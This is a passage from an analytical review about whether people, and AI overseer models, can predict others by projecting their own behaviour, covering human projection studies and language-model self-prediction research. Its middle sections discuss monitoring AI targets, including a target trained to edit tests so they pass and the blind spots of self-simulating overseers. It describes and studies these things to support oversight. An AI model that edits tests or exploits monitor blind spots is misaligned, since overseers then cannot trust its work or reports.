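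Their first study used answering-machine messages that could be sincere or sarcastic, such as one that called a comedian hilarious. Participants first read whether the caller had liked the show. Some then judged what the caller meant, while others predicted how a friend who didn't know the caller's opinion would take the message. The friend hears the same words either way, so the background story should not have affected the predictions, but it shifted them a little more than half as much as it shifted the judgements of what the caller meant.

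The theory implies that people should do worse when they have less time to adjust. In the second study, participants with three seconds to answer expected the friend to hear sarcasm 66% of the time after a negative story and 28% after a positive one. For participants who could take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The hurried group also took longer to predict that the friend would disagree with them (1,013 milliseconds) than that he would agree (820 milliseconds).

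Offering a prize for accuracy also helped. Epley and colleagues gave people cups of Coke and Pepsi, told them which was which, and asked what percentage of tasters without that information could tell. In a separate test, 50% could. People guessed 64.8% on average, or 54.4% if they could win a $50 voucher for the best estimate. So effort can remove most of the error in some tasks. The cola task may be easy to correct for, since everyone knows that unlabelled drinks are harder to identify. A reader of the Diamond Shamrock report has no such warning about the remark that seems obvious to her.

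### The case for projecting

So far, projection has looked like a mistake. Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that much of it is sound statistics. Suppose a student has no idea what share *p* of her peers would wear the sandwich board. She treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior, so her best estimate is 1/2. Then she realises that she would wear it herself. If she is like a random member of the group, the probability of this was *p*. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, tells her to weight each possible value of *p* by how likely it made what she observed. High values gain and low values lose. Her beliefs about *p* now have the density 2*p*, and the expected share is

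∫₀¹ *p* · 2*p* d*p* = 2/3

By the same reasoning, a student who would refuse should estimate 1/3. The two students' estimates differ by 33 points, but neither student has made a mistake, because each has one piece of evidence that the other lacks.

Dawes (1999) makes the point without the calculus. A behaviour's frequency in a group correlates with whether any one member shows it. Correlation is symmetric, so one member's behaviour is also evidence about the frequency. Researchers have called this inference a false consensus effect when people draw it from their own behaviour.

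The argument also shows how much one's own answer should count once others have answered. If *k* of *n* randomly chosen others say yes and the student does too, she has *k* + 1 yeses in *n* + 1 answers, and the expected share is (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 3). If she says no, it is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 3). Her own answer therefore changes the expected share by 1/(*n* + 3), which is 33 percentage points when she knows nobody else's answer, 8 after ten others have answered and 4 after twenty.

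By this standard, neither the 17-point gap in the first study by Ross and colleagues nor the 29-point gap for the real sandwich board is too large. But the uniform prior favours projection because it ignores what students already know about their peers. A 17-point gap is right for someone who already knows about three other people's answers, and too large for someone who knows more than that.

Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, challenged the assumption that relying on one's own attitudes makes predictions worse. He argued that most people are in the majority on any given question, so across many questions an average person's own answers are a fair guide to which answers are popular. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, give the example of four film actors, two liked by 70% of people and two by 30%. If liking one actor is unrelated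 to liking another, 65% of people have tastes that correlate positively with the actors' popularity, and only 8% have tastes that correlate negatively. Someone who doesn't know which group she is in should therefore bet that her tastes are typical.

### Too much weight on oneself

Krueger and Clement accept the argument but doubt that people reason this way. In their first experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and estimated how many adults would agree. The students guessed too high more often on statements they agreed with than on the others, whereas someone who projected by the right amount would be equally likely to guess too high on both. Neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the true figure after each estimate reduced it.

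Projection still made the students' estimates more accurate. The estimates correlated only weakly with the true figures (0.07), and the correlation fell to nearly zero when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. But unusual students projected as much as typical ones, so people seem to have little idea how typical they are. The less typical a student was, the larger her bias tended to be.

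The second experiment compared a student's own answer with someone else's. Ninety-seven students responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", then saw the answer of another student, supposedly drawn at random. Two random answers should count equally, but on average the students' own answer moved their final estimate by 21 points and the other student's by less than 10. They expected the other student to project by about the right amount, but did not correct for their own projection.

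In the third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed. They then imagined meeting one randomly chosen participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty. At the start, students who would have agreed themselves gave estimates 19.8 points higher than those who would have refused. After they imagined twenty people who had all agreed, the gap was still 14.9 points. Under the formula above, the gap should be 4 points after hearing from twenty others, and 14.9 points after hearing from only about four.

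The estimates were also too low. After twenty agreements and no refusals, the formula gives about 96% for a student who would agree and 91% for one who would refuse, but the students said 67% and 52%. They may have doubted that the people they imagined meeting were a random sample, but 97 other students also adjusted too little in a version with blue and red chips drawn from an urn, reaching 84% after twenty blue chips. Most of them did not change their estimate after the first chip. If people ignore a single chip but rely heavily on a single fact about themselves, they are probably not using Dawes's reasoning, even when their answers agree with it.

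### Predicting one target

An overseer usually has to predict one particular target, and its accuracy depends on both steps Van Boven describes. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether the target will edit the tests. Let *q* be the probability that the overseer correctly predicts what it would do itself, and *a* the probability that the target does the same as the overseer. The overseer attributes its predicted response to the target without adjustment.

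Its forecast is then right in two cases. It may be right about itself while the target agrees with it, which has probability *aq* if the two are independent. Or it may be wrong about itself while the target differs from it, and with only two possible answers the errors cancel. That has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). The accuracy is therefore

*A* = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

Suppose the target agrees with the overseer 90% of the time and the overseer predicts itself correctly 85% of the time. Then *A* = 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78. If the base-rate baseline is 0.80, the overseer still falls short of it, despite having good self-knowledge and a similar target.

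Rearranging the formula shows why:

*A* − ½ = 2(*a* − ½)(*q* − ½)

The overseer's advantage over a coin toss depends on the product of its advantages at each step, so a weakness at either step limits its overall accuracy. With *a* at 0.9, the overseer needs a *q* above 0.875 to beat the baseline of 0.80. If the target agrees with the overseer only half the time, the overseer's self-knowledge doesn't improve its forecasts, and if they agree less often than that, better self-knowledge makes the forecasts worse.

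The assumption of independence matters because the overseer may find it hard to predict itself in the same borderline situations where the target is likely to act differently, and then more of the errors cancel. With *a* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.85, accuracy could be as high as 0.95 if every disagreement fell where the overseer was wrong about itself, or as low as 0.75 if none did. At the top of that range, the overseer would beat the baseline, though partly by luck. On questions with many possible answers, two errors rarely cancel, and accuracy is closer to *aq*.

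Projection is also at a disadvantage when the base rate is known. Suppose 80% of a group say yes and two members are drawn at random. They agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so even a member with perfect self-knowledge who projects would predict the other correctly only 68% of the time, while always predicting "yes" would be right 80% of the time. Dawes's student should project because she doesn't know what most people would do. Once she knows, her own answer adds nothing unless she and the other person are more alike than two random members of the group.

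### When misbehaviour is rare

Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most for oversight. In an invented example, an overseer must predict a target's behaviour in 1,000 situations, and the target misbehaves in 50. The overseer itself would misbehave in 12, including 10 of those 50. The table compares an overseer that simulates itself perfectly, one that always predicts good behaviour, and a cautious one that flags 100 situations, 40 of them correctly.

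| Method | Correct forecasts | Misbehaviour caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict good behaviour | 95.0% | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| Perfect self-simulation | 95.8% | 10 of 50 | 2 |
| Cautious flagging | 93.0% | 40 of 50 | 60 |

Perfect self-simulation has the highest accuracy but catches only 20% of the misbehaviour, whereas the cautious overseer catches 80%. Which is better depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. If a person only has to spend a few minutes reading a transcript, 60 false alarms may be acceptable to catch 30 more cases.

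Self-simulation also has to be almost perfect to keep its small advantage. In this example, *a* is 0.958 because the two models differ in 42 situations. If the overseer's errors in predicting its own behaviour are independent of those differences, nine errors per 1,000 situations are enough to bring its accuracy below 95.0%.

An overseer that is better behaved than its target should treat "I would do that" as a serious warning but take very little reassurance from "I would not". When the overseer finds that it would misbehave, the target misbehaves too in 10 cases out of 12, so the probability of misbehaviour rises from 5% to 83%. When it finds that it would behave well, the target still misbehaves in 40 cases out of 988, so the probability falls only from 5% to 4%.

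### When the overseer is not a random draw

Dawes's argument requires the person making the estimate to be, in effect, a random draw from the group she is estimating. Krueger and Clement state this condition when they say that the source of an observation does not matter as long as the sampling is random. People seem to respect the condition to some extent. In an earlier study that Krueger and Clement describe, people projected too much onto the general population and their own gender, but not onto the other gender.

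Training can make an overseer's own behaviour poor evidence about a model that is otherwise very similar to it. Suppose a developer takes a copy of the overseer and trains it to edit tests whenever doing so would make them pass. The copy may still answer almost every other question as the overseer would, so the two would score as very similar overall. But the overseer's own response to a failing test would no longer indicate what the copy will do.

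Selection can also undermine the inference, even when nobody has altered the target. Suppose a company tests ten models and picks one that never edited a test to be the overseer. When this overseer correctly predicts that it would leave the tests alone, it learns almost nothing about the other nine. Under Bayes's rule, an observation is evidence only if it was more likely under some hypotheses than under others, and the company's choice guaranteed this one. The formula that raised the student's estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 therefore does not apply. At most, the overseer can conclude that at least one of the ten behaves well.

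The same problem arises when an overseer examines a target because someone suspects it of misbehaving. The suspicion is evidence that the target differs from ordinary models, including the overseer, in the behaviour under investigation. In the example of 1,000 situations, the two models agree 95.8% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time in the 50 situations where the target misbehaves. An overseer that relied on the overall figure would trust its own behaviour too much as a guide to the target's in those 50 situations, where it is least informative.

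## Can language models predict their own behaviour?

An overseer that forecasts a target's behaviour by simulating itself must first predict its own behaviour accurately. In the projection formula, *q* stood for this accuracy, and its values were invented. Since 2024, researchers have measured it in real models, mostly on questions with short answers.

### First attempts

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. One task shows a model a piece of text and asks which token it would produce next. Another describes a situation in which two decision rules apply equally well and asks the model which one it would use. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did somewhat well at predicting their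 own output, but none was more than marginally above chance at predicting its decision rule.

A model can score well on the next-token task without self-knowledge. Almost any model would continue "the cat sat on the" with "mat", so a model can often predict its own next token from common patterns in English alone. To test for self-knowledge, researchers have to compare the model's predictions about itself with an outsider's predictions about it.

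### The hypothetical question

Binder and colleagues made that comparison in *Looking Inward*. In one example, the object-level prompt asks for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and the model answers "Honduras". In a separate session, the model gets a hypothetical question about what the second character of its output would be if it received that prompt. The right answer is "o". The model has to reply without chain of thought, so it can't write out "Honduras" and look for the letter. Other questions ask whether a number would be even, or whether the output would favour a short-term or a long-term option.

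Without special training, models scored close to the base-rate baseline. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of such questions, using its own object-level behaviour as the correct answers. They tested the models on held-out datasets, because a model could answer familiar prompts from memory. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Many of these questions have more than two possible answers, so 49.4% is much better than guessing, but it is still low for an overseer. If an overseer predicted itself as well as the trained GPT-4o did, and its target agreed with it on 90% of prompts, projection would give the right forecast (*aq*) only about 44% of the time.

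The training may have taught GPT-4o to use an ability it already had, or given it new knowledge of its own habits. The results on held-out datasets make the second explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because some habits, such as a preference for certain words, carry over from one kind of prompt to another. Another model could also learn such habits from enough examples.

### Against an outsider

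In cross-prediction, a model forecasts the object-level behaviour of a different model. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the behaviour of Meta's Llama 70B, and Llama 70B on the behaviour of GPT-4o. This gave each predictor the same kind of evidence about its target that the target had received about itself.

| Target | Accuracy of the target about itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
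| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama 70B each predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the result cannot be explained by one of them being the better forecaster overall. More training data did not close the gap, as cross-prediction accuracy levelled off at 35.2%. Binder and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own behaviour, meaning information that an outside model with the same evidence lacks. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) cautions that large differences between models complicate such comparisons, since a model might be best at predicting models similar to itself.

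The advantage also disappeared on questions about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The outsider did about as well as the model itself, with the two scores only two points apart (76.5% and 74.5%). The reason may be that giving way to users follows a pattern that an outsider can learn from examples, whereas very little in Llama's other answers would reveal which country it names after Fiji. Although this exception appears in an appendix, it is important for oversight, because an overseer is far more likely to need to predict sycophancy than the second letter of a country's name.

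### Spread and change

Binder and colleagues ran two further tests to find out what the trained models had learned. One tested calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often things happen. Suppose a model, sampled many times on the same prompt, gives answers whose second character is "o" in 70% of cases and "e" in 30%. A well-calibrated model would put about 70% of its probability on "o" when asked the hypothetical question.

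The training examples contained only each model's most likely behaviour, not the spread of its behaviour. Even so, the probabilities in the models' self-predictions followed the actual spread fairly well, and better than an outsider's predictions did. A model could do this without knowing how variable it is. If it internally produced an answer each time and reported that answer's second character, its reports would vary in the same proportions as its answers.

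In the other test, Binder and colleagues took a model that had already learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again to change its answers to object-level prompts. The altered model's forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the first round of training had only stored facts about the model, its forecasts should still have fit its old behaviour.

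A simpler process could produce part of this result. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its reply would be a label from a random set of 50. They then asked it what its first or second word would be, a question that had never appeared in the training, and found that it had become better at naming the label. But the training had tied the labels to the questions, so the model could have produced the right label whatever it was asked about them. The researchers also let it choose only among the 50 labels. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, giving the answer itself would not have been enough, because "Honduras" is the wrong reply when the model is asked for the second character of its answer. The 35.4% is therefore better evidence that the forecasts depended on the model's current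 behaviour, although it is well short of GPT-4o's 49.4%.

### First the answer, then its property

Binder and colleagues favour the explanation that the trained model simulates itself, first computing "Honduras" without writing it and then working out "o" from that answer.

This would explain the main results. A model has its own way of arriving at "Honduras", which an outsider has to infer from examples. When fine-tuning changes the answer, it also changes the forecast, because the forecast depends on the process that produces the answer. If that process splits probability between "Honduras" and "Kenya", the forecast will be split between "o" and "e".

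A sceptic could object that the trained model has only learned to ignore the words about what it would do. It might treat the question as "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?" Models can answer some two-step questions like this without writing out the first step. For example, they can name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton", which doesn't require self-knowledge.

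The objection is probably right about how the model reads the question, but it doesn't rule out the proposed mechanism. No country is the correct one to follow Laos, Peru and Fiji, so a model that answers the plainer question still has to use the country it would have picked itself. Stich and Nichols called this actual-situation simulation, as when someone does a sum to predict a colleague's answer. The objection does show that the method needs little self-knowledge, because a model can forecast its answer correctly without representing the answer as its own. When a prompt has a well-known correct answer, the forecast shows only that the model knows it.

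The models' failures also fit the two-step account. Binder and colleagues found that the trained models could not reliably predict their own behaviour on tasks with long outputs. Suppose the object-level prompt is to write a three-paragraph film review, and the hypothetical question is whether the review would be favourable. A model may have nearly worked out a one-word answer before it writes anything, but a review, like a coding session, is too long for it to simulate before it has to reply.

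A model with a stored description of itself should have found the review easier to predict. If it had learned that it tends to dislike violent films, it could predict a negative review of one without composing any of it. The failure on long outputs is therefore some evidence against stored self-descriptions. It is not direct evidence for simulation, because the failure could have other causes. Long outputs vary more between runs, which makes them harder to predict by any method, and the training may have taught a skill too narrow to extend to them. To show that the model simulates its answer, researchers would have to find that answer inside the model before the model writes it.

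### Whether to call it introspection

Binder and colleagues define introspection as gaining knowledge that originates in the model's internal states rather than in its training data. Self-simulation counts as introspection by that definition. Binder and colleagues state their scope more carefully in the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They note that human introspection covers a broad range of abilities and say that they study one specific capability, access to facts about oneself.

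In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection requires more than privileged access. They accept that a model simulating its own response has such access, but they also require a second set of internal states that represent the first, as when a person thinks "my answer was a guess". A model can compute "Honduras" and take its second letter without this second set. Lindsey interprets the results similarly. In his view, models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but the experiments do not show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

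The dispute matters to anyone who hopes to learn about a model's inner states by asking it, but it matters much less for forecasting. An overseer needs to know what it would do, and a forecast from plain simulation is as useful as an equally accurate one from self-awareness.

### Later replications

Four newer open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, have since shown a similar gain from training. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about properties of its next response, such as the second word, and tested it on categories of prompt it had not seen.

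| Model | Before training | After training | Base-rate baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | 38.4% |

All four models improved with training. Two were already well above the baseline before it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by nearly 24 points, unlike the models Binder and colleagues tested in 2024. The two studies used different questions, so this may not mean that newer models are better at predicting themselves. Blandfort and Pawar do not report a comparison with an outsider trained on the same answers, so they have replicated the gain from training but not the advantage over an outsider. The training also did not help with a broader task, predicting how often a model would behave in a certain way across many situations. The correlation between Llama's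 forecasts and its actual rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

Naphade and colleagues tested whether models with no self-prediction training could still predict themselves better than other models could. In one task of 200 questions, a model had to predict one of the first ten words of its reply, again without chain of thought. Accuracy ranged from 38.2% to 60.4%, with Llama 3.3 70B scoring highest. Across this task and three others, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the other models had not been trained on the target's answers, as they had been in Binder and colleagues' study. They may have done worse because they lacked evidence about the target, which a few thousand examples could have provided.

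Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to estimate how likely an edit to a prompt was to change their own answer or another model's. They found that models were not consistently better at predicting themselves than other models were at predicting them. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B better than Llama predicted itself, but self-prediction did have an advantage when Qwen3-8B was paired with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depended at least as much on the predicting model's general ability as on whether it was predicting itself.

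This does not refute Binder and colleagues, because the tasks are very different. Zeng and colleagues used smaller models than GPT-4o and Llama 70B, and trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of showing the model what they are. Their question is also harder to answer by simulation. To estimate how often an edit will change its answer, a model would have to simulate its responses to the original and edited prompts, compare them, and allow for the variation in both. If models can run only one short simulation at a time, their privileged access would help little here, and the more capable forecaster should predict better. Zeng and colleagues found roughly this, though they did not test this explanation.

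They also found that much stronger models made mistakes in predicting their own behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine runs out of ten, and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models had predicted that the addition would not change their answer.

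In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 had to predict how often its solution to a programming exercise would call any of a list of common built-in functions. It gave a probability of 92% because it thought most programmers would use `max()`, but only one of its five solutions called a listed function. Its explanation reads like theory-based prediction, using a reasonable theory about programmers that didn't fit Opus 4.7. The model was free to write out its reasoning here, so it could have drafted a solution and checked it. This suggests that a model may not simulate itself even when it has room to do so.

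### Looking inside

Testing the two-step account directly requires access to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. An experimenter could look for a trace of "Honduras" in the activations while the model answers the hypothetical question, then replace it with the trace of "Angola". If the reply changed from "o" to "n", the model would have been using the unwritten answer. The experiments that have looked inside models so far were designed to answer other questions, and none settles whether the account is correct.

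Naphade and colleagues came closest, by testing whether a model can predict the outcome of its own reasoning. They had a model choose between two actions in an ethical dilemma ten times, writing a chain of thought each time, to find its usual choice. They then asked it to predict that choice without a chain of thought and, separately, to choose immediately, as a gut reaction. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its gut reactions were. This suggests some foresight about a long output, which Binder and colleagues had found models failed to predict. However, the measure of closeness penalises confident errors heavily, so the predictions could also have scored better merely because the model was less certain when making them.

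The researchers examined Qwen3-32B to see what the request for a prediction changed. The model's internal leanings began to differ between the two requests at its sixtieth layer. There, it drew on more parts of the prompt when predicting than when giving a gut reaction. Transferring this pattern into the gut-reaction runs reproduced 23.9% of the difference. Naphade and colleagues suggest that the model was considering the dilemma more broadly. This would make its quick answer more like a reasoned one, but it could do so without the model simulating the reasoning. The task also has no second step in which the model computes a property of its answer.

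Other work tests whether models can read their own activations. Lindsey inserted the representation of a concept into the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything, and sometimes they did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, treats this kind of result as the most direct evidence of privileged access. The survey adds that a model trained to explain a target's activations usually does better if it starts as a copy of the target rather than as a different model. Singh and colleagues varied Lindsey's test on four open-weight models. In some trials, they evoked the concept through the wording of the prompt instead of inserting it into the activations. The models often reported an insertion anyway, so they may only have been detecting that something was unusual. Both tests measure whether a model notices a disturbance,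 which is a different ability from forecasting an answer.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis close to the two-step account. They think that when a model gets a hypothetical question, its activations already contain the answer it would give, and fine-tuning only has to teach it to read that answer out. But the activations at any one moment don't contain the rate at which the model behaves in some way across many situations, so it can't read that rate out. This would explain why their training improved forecasts about single prompts but hardly affected forecasts of rates. They call this an interpretation and propose tests that they did not run. In one test, the model would have to write its answer to each item before making its forecast. A sharp rise in accuracy would mean that the model can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted.

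An overseer could also put the question to a fresh copy of itself instead of forecasting its own answer. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were very poor at estimating what they would have decided if a prompt had been different, so the researchers let them send the altered prompt to themselves and read the reply. This literal self-simulation brings *q* close to 1 if the overseer runs enough copies to average out the randomness of sampling. The accuracy of projection then depends almost entirely on how often the target does what the overseer would do.

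## Does a model know itself, or does it predict whatever resembles it?

Binder and colleagues attributed their trained models' advantage in predicting themselves to privileged access, but similarity might explain it instead. If a model predicts other models better the more they resemble it, it would predict itself best of all, since nothing resembles it more. This would be true even if the model knew nothing about itself that an outsider could not know.

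To rule out the possibility that self-prediction's advantage comes only from similarity, researchers need an outsider that is almost identical to the target. If this near-twin predicts the target as well as the target predicts itself, similarity would explain the advantage. Binder and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Llama 70B, which come from different companies. Naphade and colleagues compared each model with a varied group of outsiders, on tasks chosen because the models' answers differed widely. This made it hard to succeed by guessing what any model would say, but it also meant that the outsiders behaved unlike the target, so similarity alone would give self-prediction its largest advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour more than other models' explanations did, but the same doubt applies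 because all the other models came from different families.

### A test with near-twins

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* controls for similarity between models. Song, Hu and Mahowald tested 21 open-weight models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. These included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random seed, so they saw the same training data in different orders.

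The researchers measured each model's preferences between two sentences in two ways. One sentence might be "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk", and the other the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences as pieces of text:

direct preference = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

For the prompted measure, the researchers asked the model about the sentences and told it to answer "1" or "2". The prompted preference is log *P*("1") − log *P*("2"), averaged over both orders of the sentences so that a bias toward answering "1" would cancel out. Most of the eight wordings of the question asked for a judgement about English, such as which sentence was grammatically correct, but some asked the model to predict which sentence it was more likely to produce.

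The direct preference shows which sentence the model is more likely to write. If a model knows this about itself, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a near-twin. Song, Hu and Mahowald compared every pairing of the 21 models on 294 sentence pairs that had produced some disagreement.

The prompted and direct preferences correlated weakly, never above 0.25 even within a single model, so one accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in the other. Both measures usually favoured the grammatical sentence in the full set of pairs, so the models were not simply confused by the questions. A model's prompted preferences did not correlate significantly more with its own direct preferences than with those of a seed twin, another model of the same family, or a version of the same model before or after its training to follow instructions.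 The correlation was higher than with an unrelated model, but only by about 0.03. Among the OLMo models alone, the average correlation was 0.145 between different models and 0.011 lower within the same model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then ran a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors. They measured the similarity of two models by the correlation between their direct preferences, and fitted this equation:

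match = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × similarity + an adjustment for how the two models are related

The adjustment is zero when a model is paired with itself. If models knew something extra about themselves, the adjustments for other pairings would be negative. They were slightly positive, at 0.004 for seed twins, 0.020 for versions before and after instruction training, and about 0.05 for both family members and unrelated models. The match rose with similarity (*b*₁ was 0.10), but there was no extra advantage when a model was paired with itself.

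In a second experiment, Song, Hu and Mahowald asked models to choose between two endings for a text, such as "marriage" and "fielder" for a sentence about Van Gogh declaring his love and proposing. Nearly all models prefer the right word in ordinary text, so the researchers added 1,000 nonsense sentences and 1,000 strings of random words, which have no correct ending for the models to agree on. Similarity between models predicted the match on every kind of text, and the researchers again found no same-model effect. On recent news, the correlation for different OLMo models averaged 0.395, which left more room for an advantage than the grammar task had, but pairing a model with itself raised the correlation by only 0.003.

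### What the missing effect rules out

The lack of a same-model effect in the regression is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because a model with complete access to its own preferences would produce the same result. If a model's prompted preferences matched its direct preferences perfectly, their correlation with another model's direct preferences would equal the similarity of the two models. A model with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.9, and the model itself would score 1. Its own score would fall on the same line as the others, so the regression would find no same-model effect. The low correlations are stronger evidence, because a model with good access to its own preferences would have scored far above 0.25 when paired with itself.

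By the same reasoning, if an overseer predicts other models by simulating itself, its accuracy should decline gradually as the targets become less similar to it. The similarity objection undermines the claim that models have special knowledge of themselves, but it does not show that they fail to simulate themselves.

The conflict with Binder and colleagues is also limited, because Song, Hu and Mahowald tested models without training them to predict themselves. Before such training, Binder and colleagues' models also scored close to the base-rate baseline. Song, Hu and Mahowald suggest that the earlier study may have found an advantage because it trained its models and did not control for similarity. They also accept that larger, closed models might do better. Researchers could settle the matter by training a model and its near-twin on the model's answers, then checking whether the model still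 predicted itself better than the near-twin did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes the grammar study as showing that similarity largely explained models' advantage in reporting on themselves. That goes a little too far if it includes models trained to predict themselves, which the study did not test.

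### The dispute over sampling temperature

Part of the disagreement is about what should count as self-knowledge. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a lightweight definition in which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report.

Comșa and Shanahan's main example is sampling temperature. A model cannot look up this setting, and when asked to estimate it, Google's Gemini usually answered that it had none. They asked Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether the temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote a plain fact about the size of elephants and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "high". The report met their definition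 because the temperature had affected the sentence, which in turn had affected the report.

Not every self-description reflects self-knowledge. Gemini's description of how it wrote a poem included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this to imitation of human writers. They used examples like this to clarify the concept of introspection and did not try to measure how often such reports are right.

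Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too easy to meet. If someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can say correctly whether he has a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the thermometer. The researchers propose that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

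They tested four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked each model for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and specified that it be "factual", "crazy" or neither. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models seem to have judged the sentence by its style without allowing for the instruction that produced it.

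In a second test, the models judged sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures. A model either judged its own sentence right after writing it, or saw a sentence and the request behind it and judged the temperature of whichever model had written it. Accuracy was no better than chance in either case, and models had no advantage over an outsider when judging their own sentences.

The probability a model gave to each word in its sentence is one clue to its temperature that the text alone does not contain. A model that could check these probabilities could estimate the temperature even if someone had asked for a crazy sentence. Nothing in the results suggests that the models did this. A near-twin would compute similar probabilities, so it could use the clue almost as well.

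An overseer gains little from a report that a model produces by reading its own output, because the overseer can read that output too. It would gain more from a report based on information it cannot see.

### Looking only where models disagree

Models may have such information without being able to report it. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations as it reads a question reveal whether it will answer correctly, and whether they reveal more than another model's activations do.

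The study used probes, simple classifiers that learn to predict something from a model's activations. A self-probe uses the target model's own activations to predict whether the target will answer a question correctly. An external probe makes the same prediction from the activations of a different model that reads the same question. The targets were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which are similar in size, and the questions covered facts and mathematics.

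Self-probes had no consistent advantage on the full sets of questions. External probes did about as well for all three models on mathematics, and for two of the three on factual questions. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe trained on Gemma's activations could predict Llama's success by detecting whether Gemma would succeed. This is projection by a classifier, and it works well when two models have the same strengths.

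Ashuach and colleagues also scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, self-probes did better in all nine combinations of target and factual dataset, closing roughly 5% of the gap between the best external probe and a perfect score. The advantage was close to zero in the models' early layers and grew in later ones, which would fit the model gradually retrieving a fact from memory. In mathematics, self-probes still had no advantage. Whether a model knows a particular fact depends on what it happened to learn, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on the problem itself, which another model can also read.

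Scoring only the disagreements puts the external probe at a disadvantage. If it has learned to detect when its own model will succeed, that signal now leads it to wrong predictions about the other model. The 5% may therefore overstate what a self-probe would add on ordinary questions. But the signal can mislead only if activations contain information specific to one model, so the result is still evidence that such information exists. It is not evidence that models can use this information when asked for a forecast, because a separate classifier read the activations. Ashuach and colleagues repeated the analysis with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, and found much the same pattern, although the self-probe's advantage disappeared for that model on one of the three factual datasets.

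### Can a model change its internal state?

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) tests whether models can use private information to control their own activations. The idea comes from neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score based on it.

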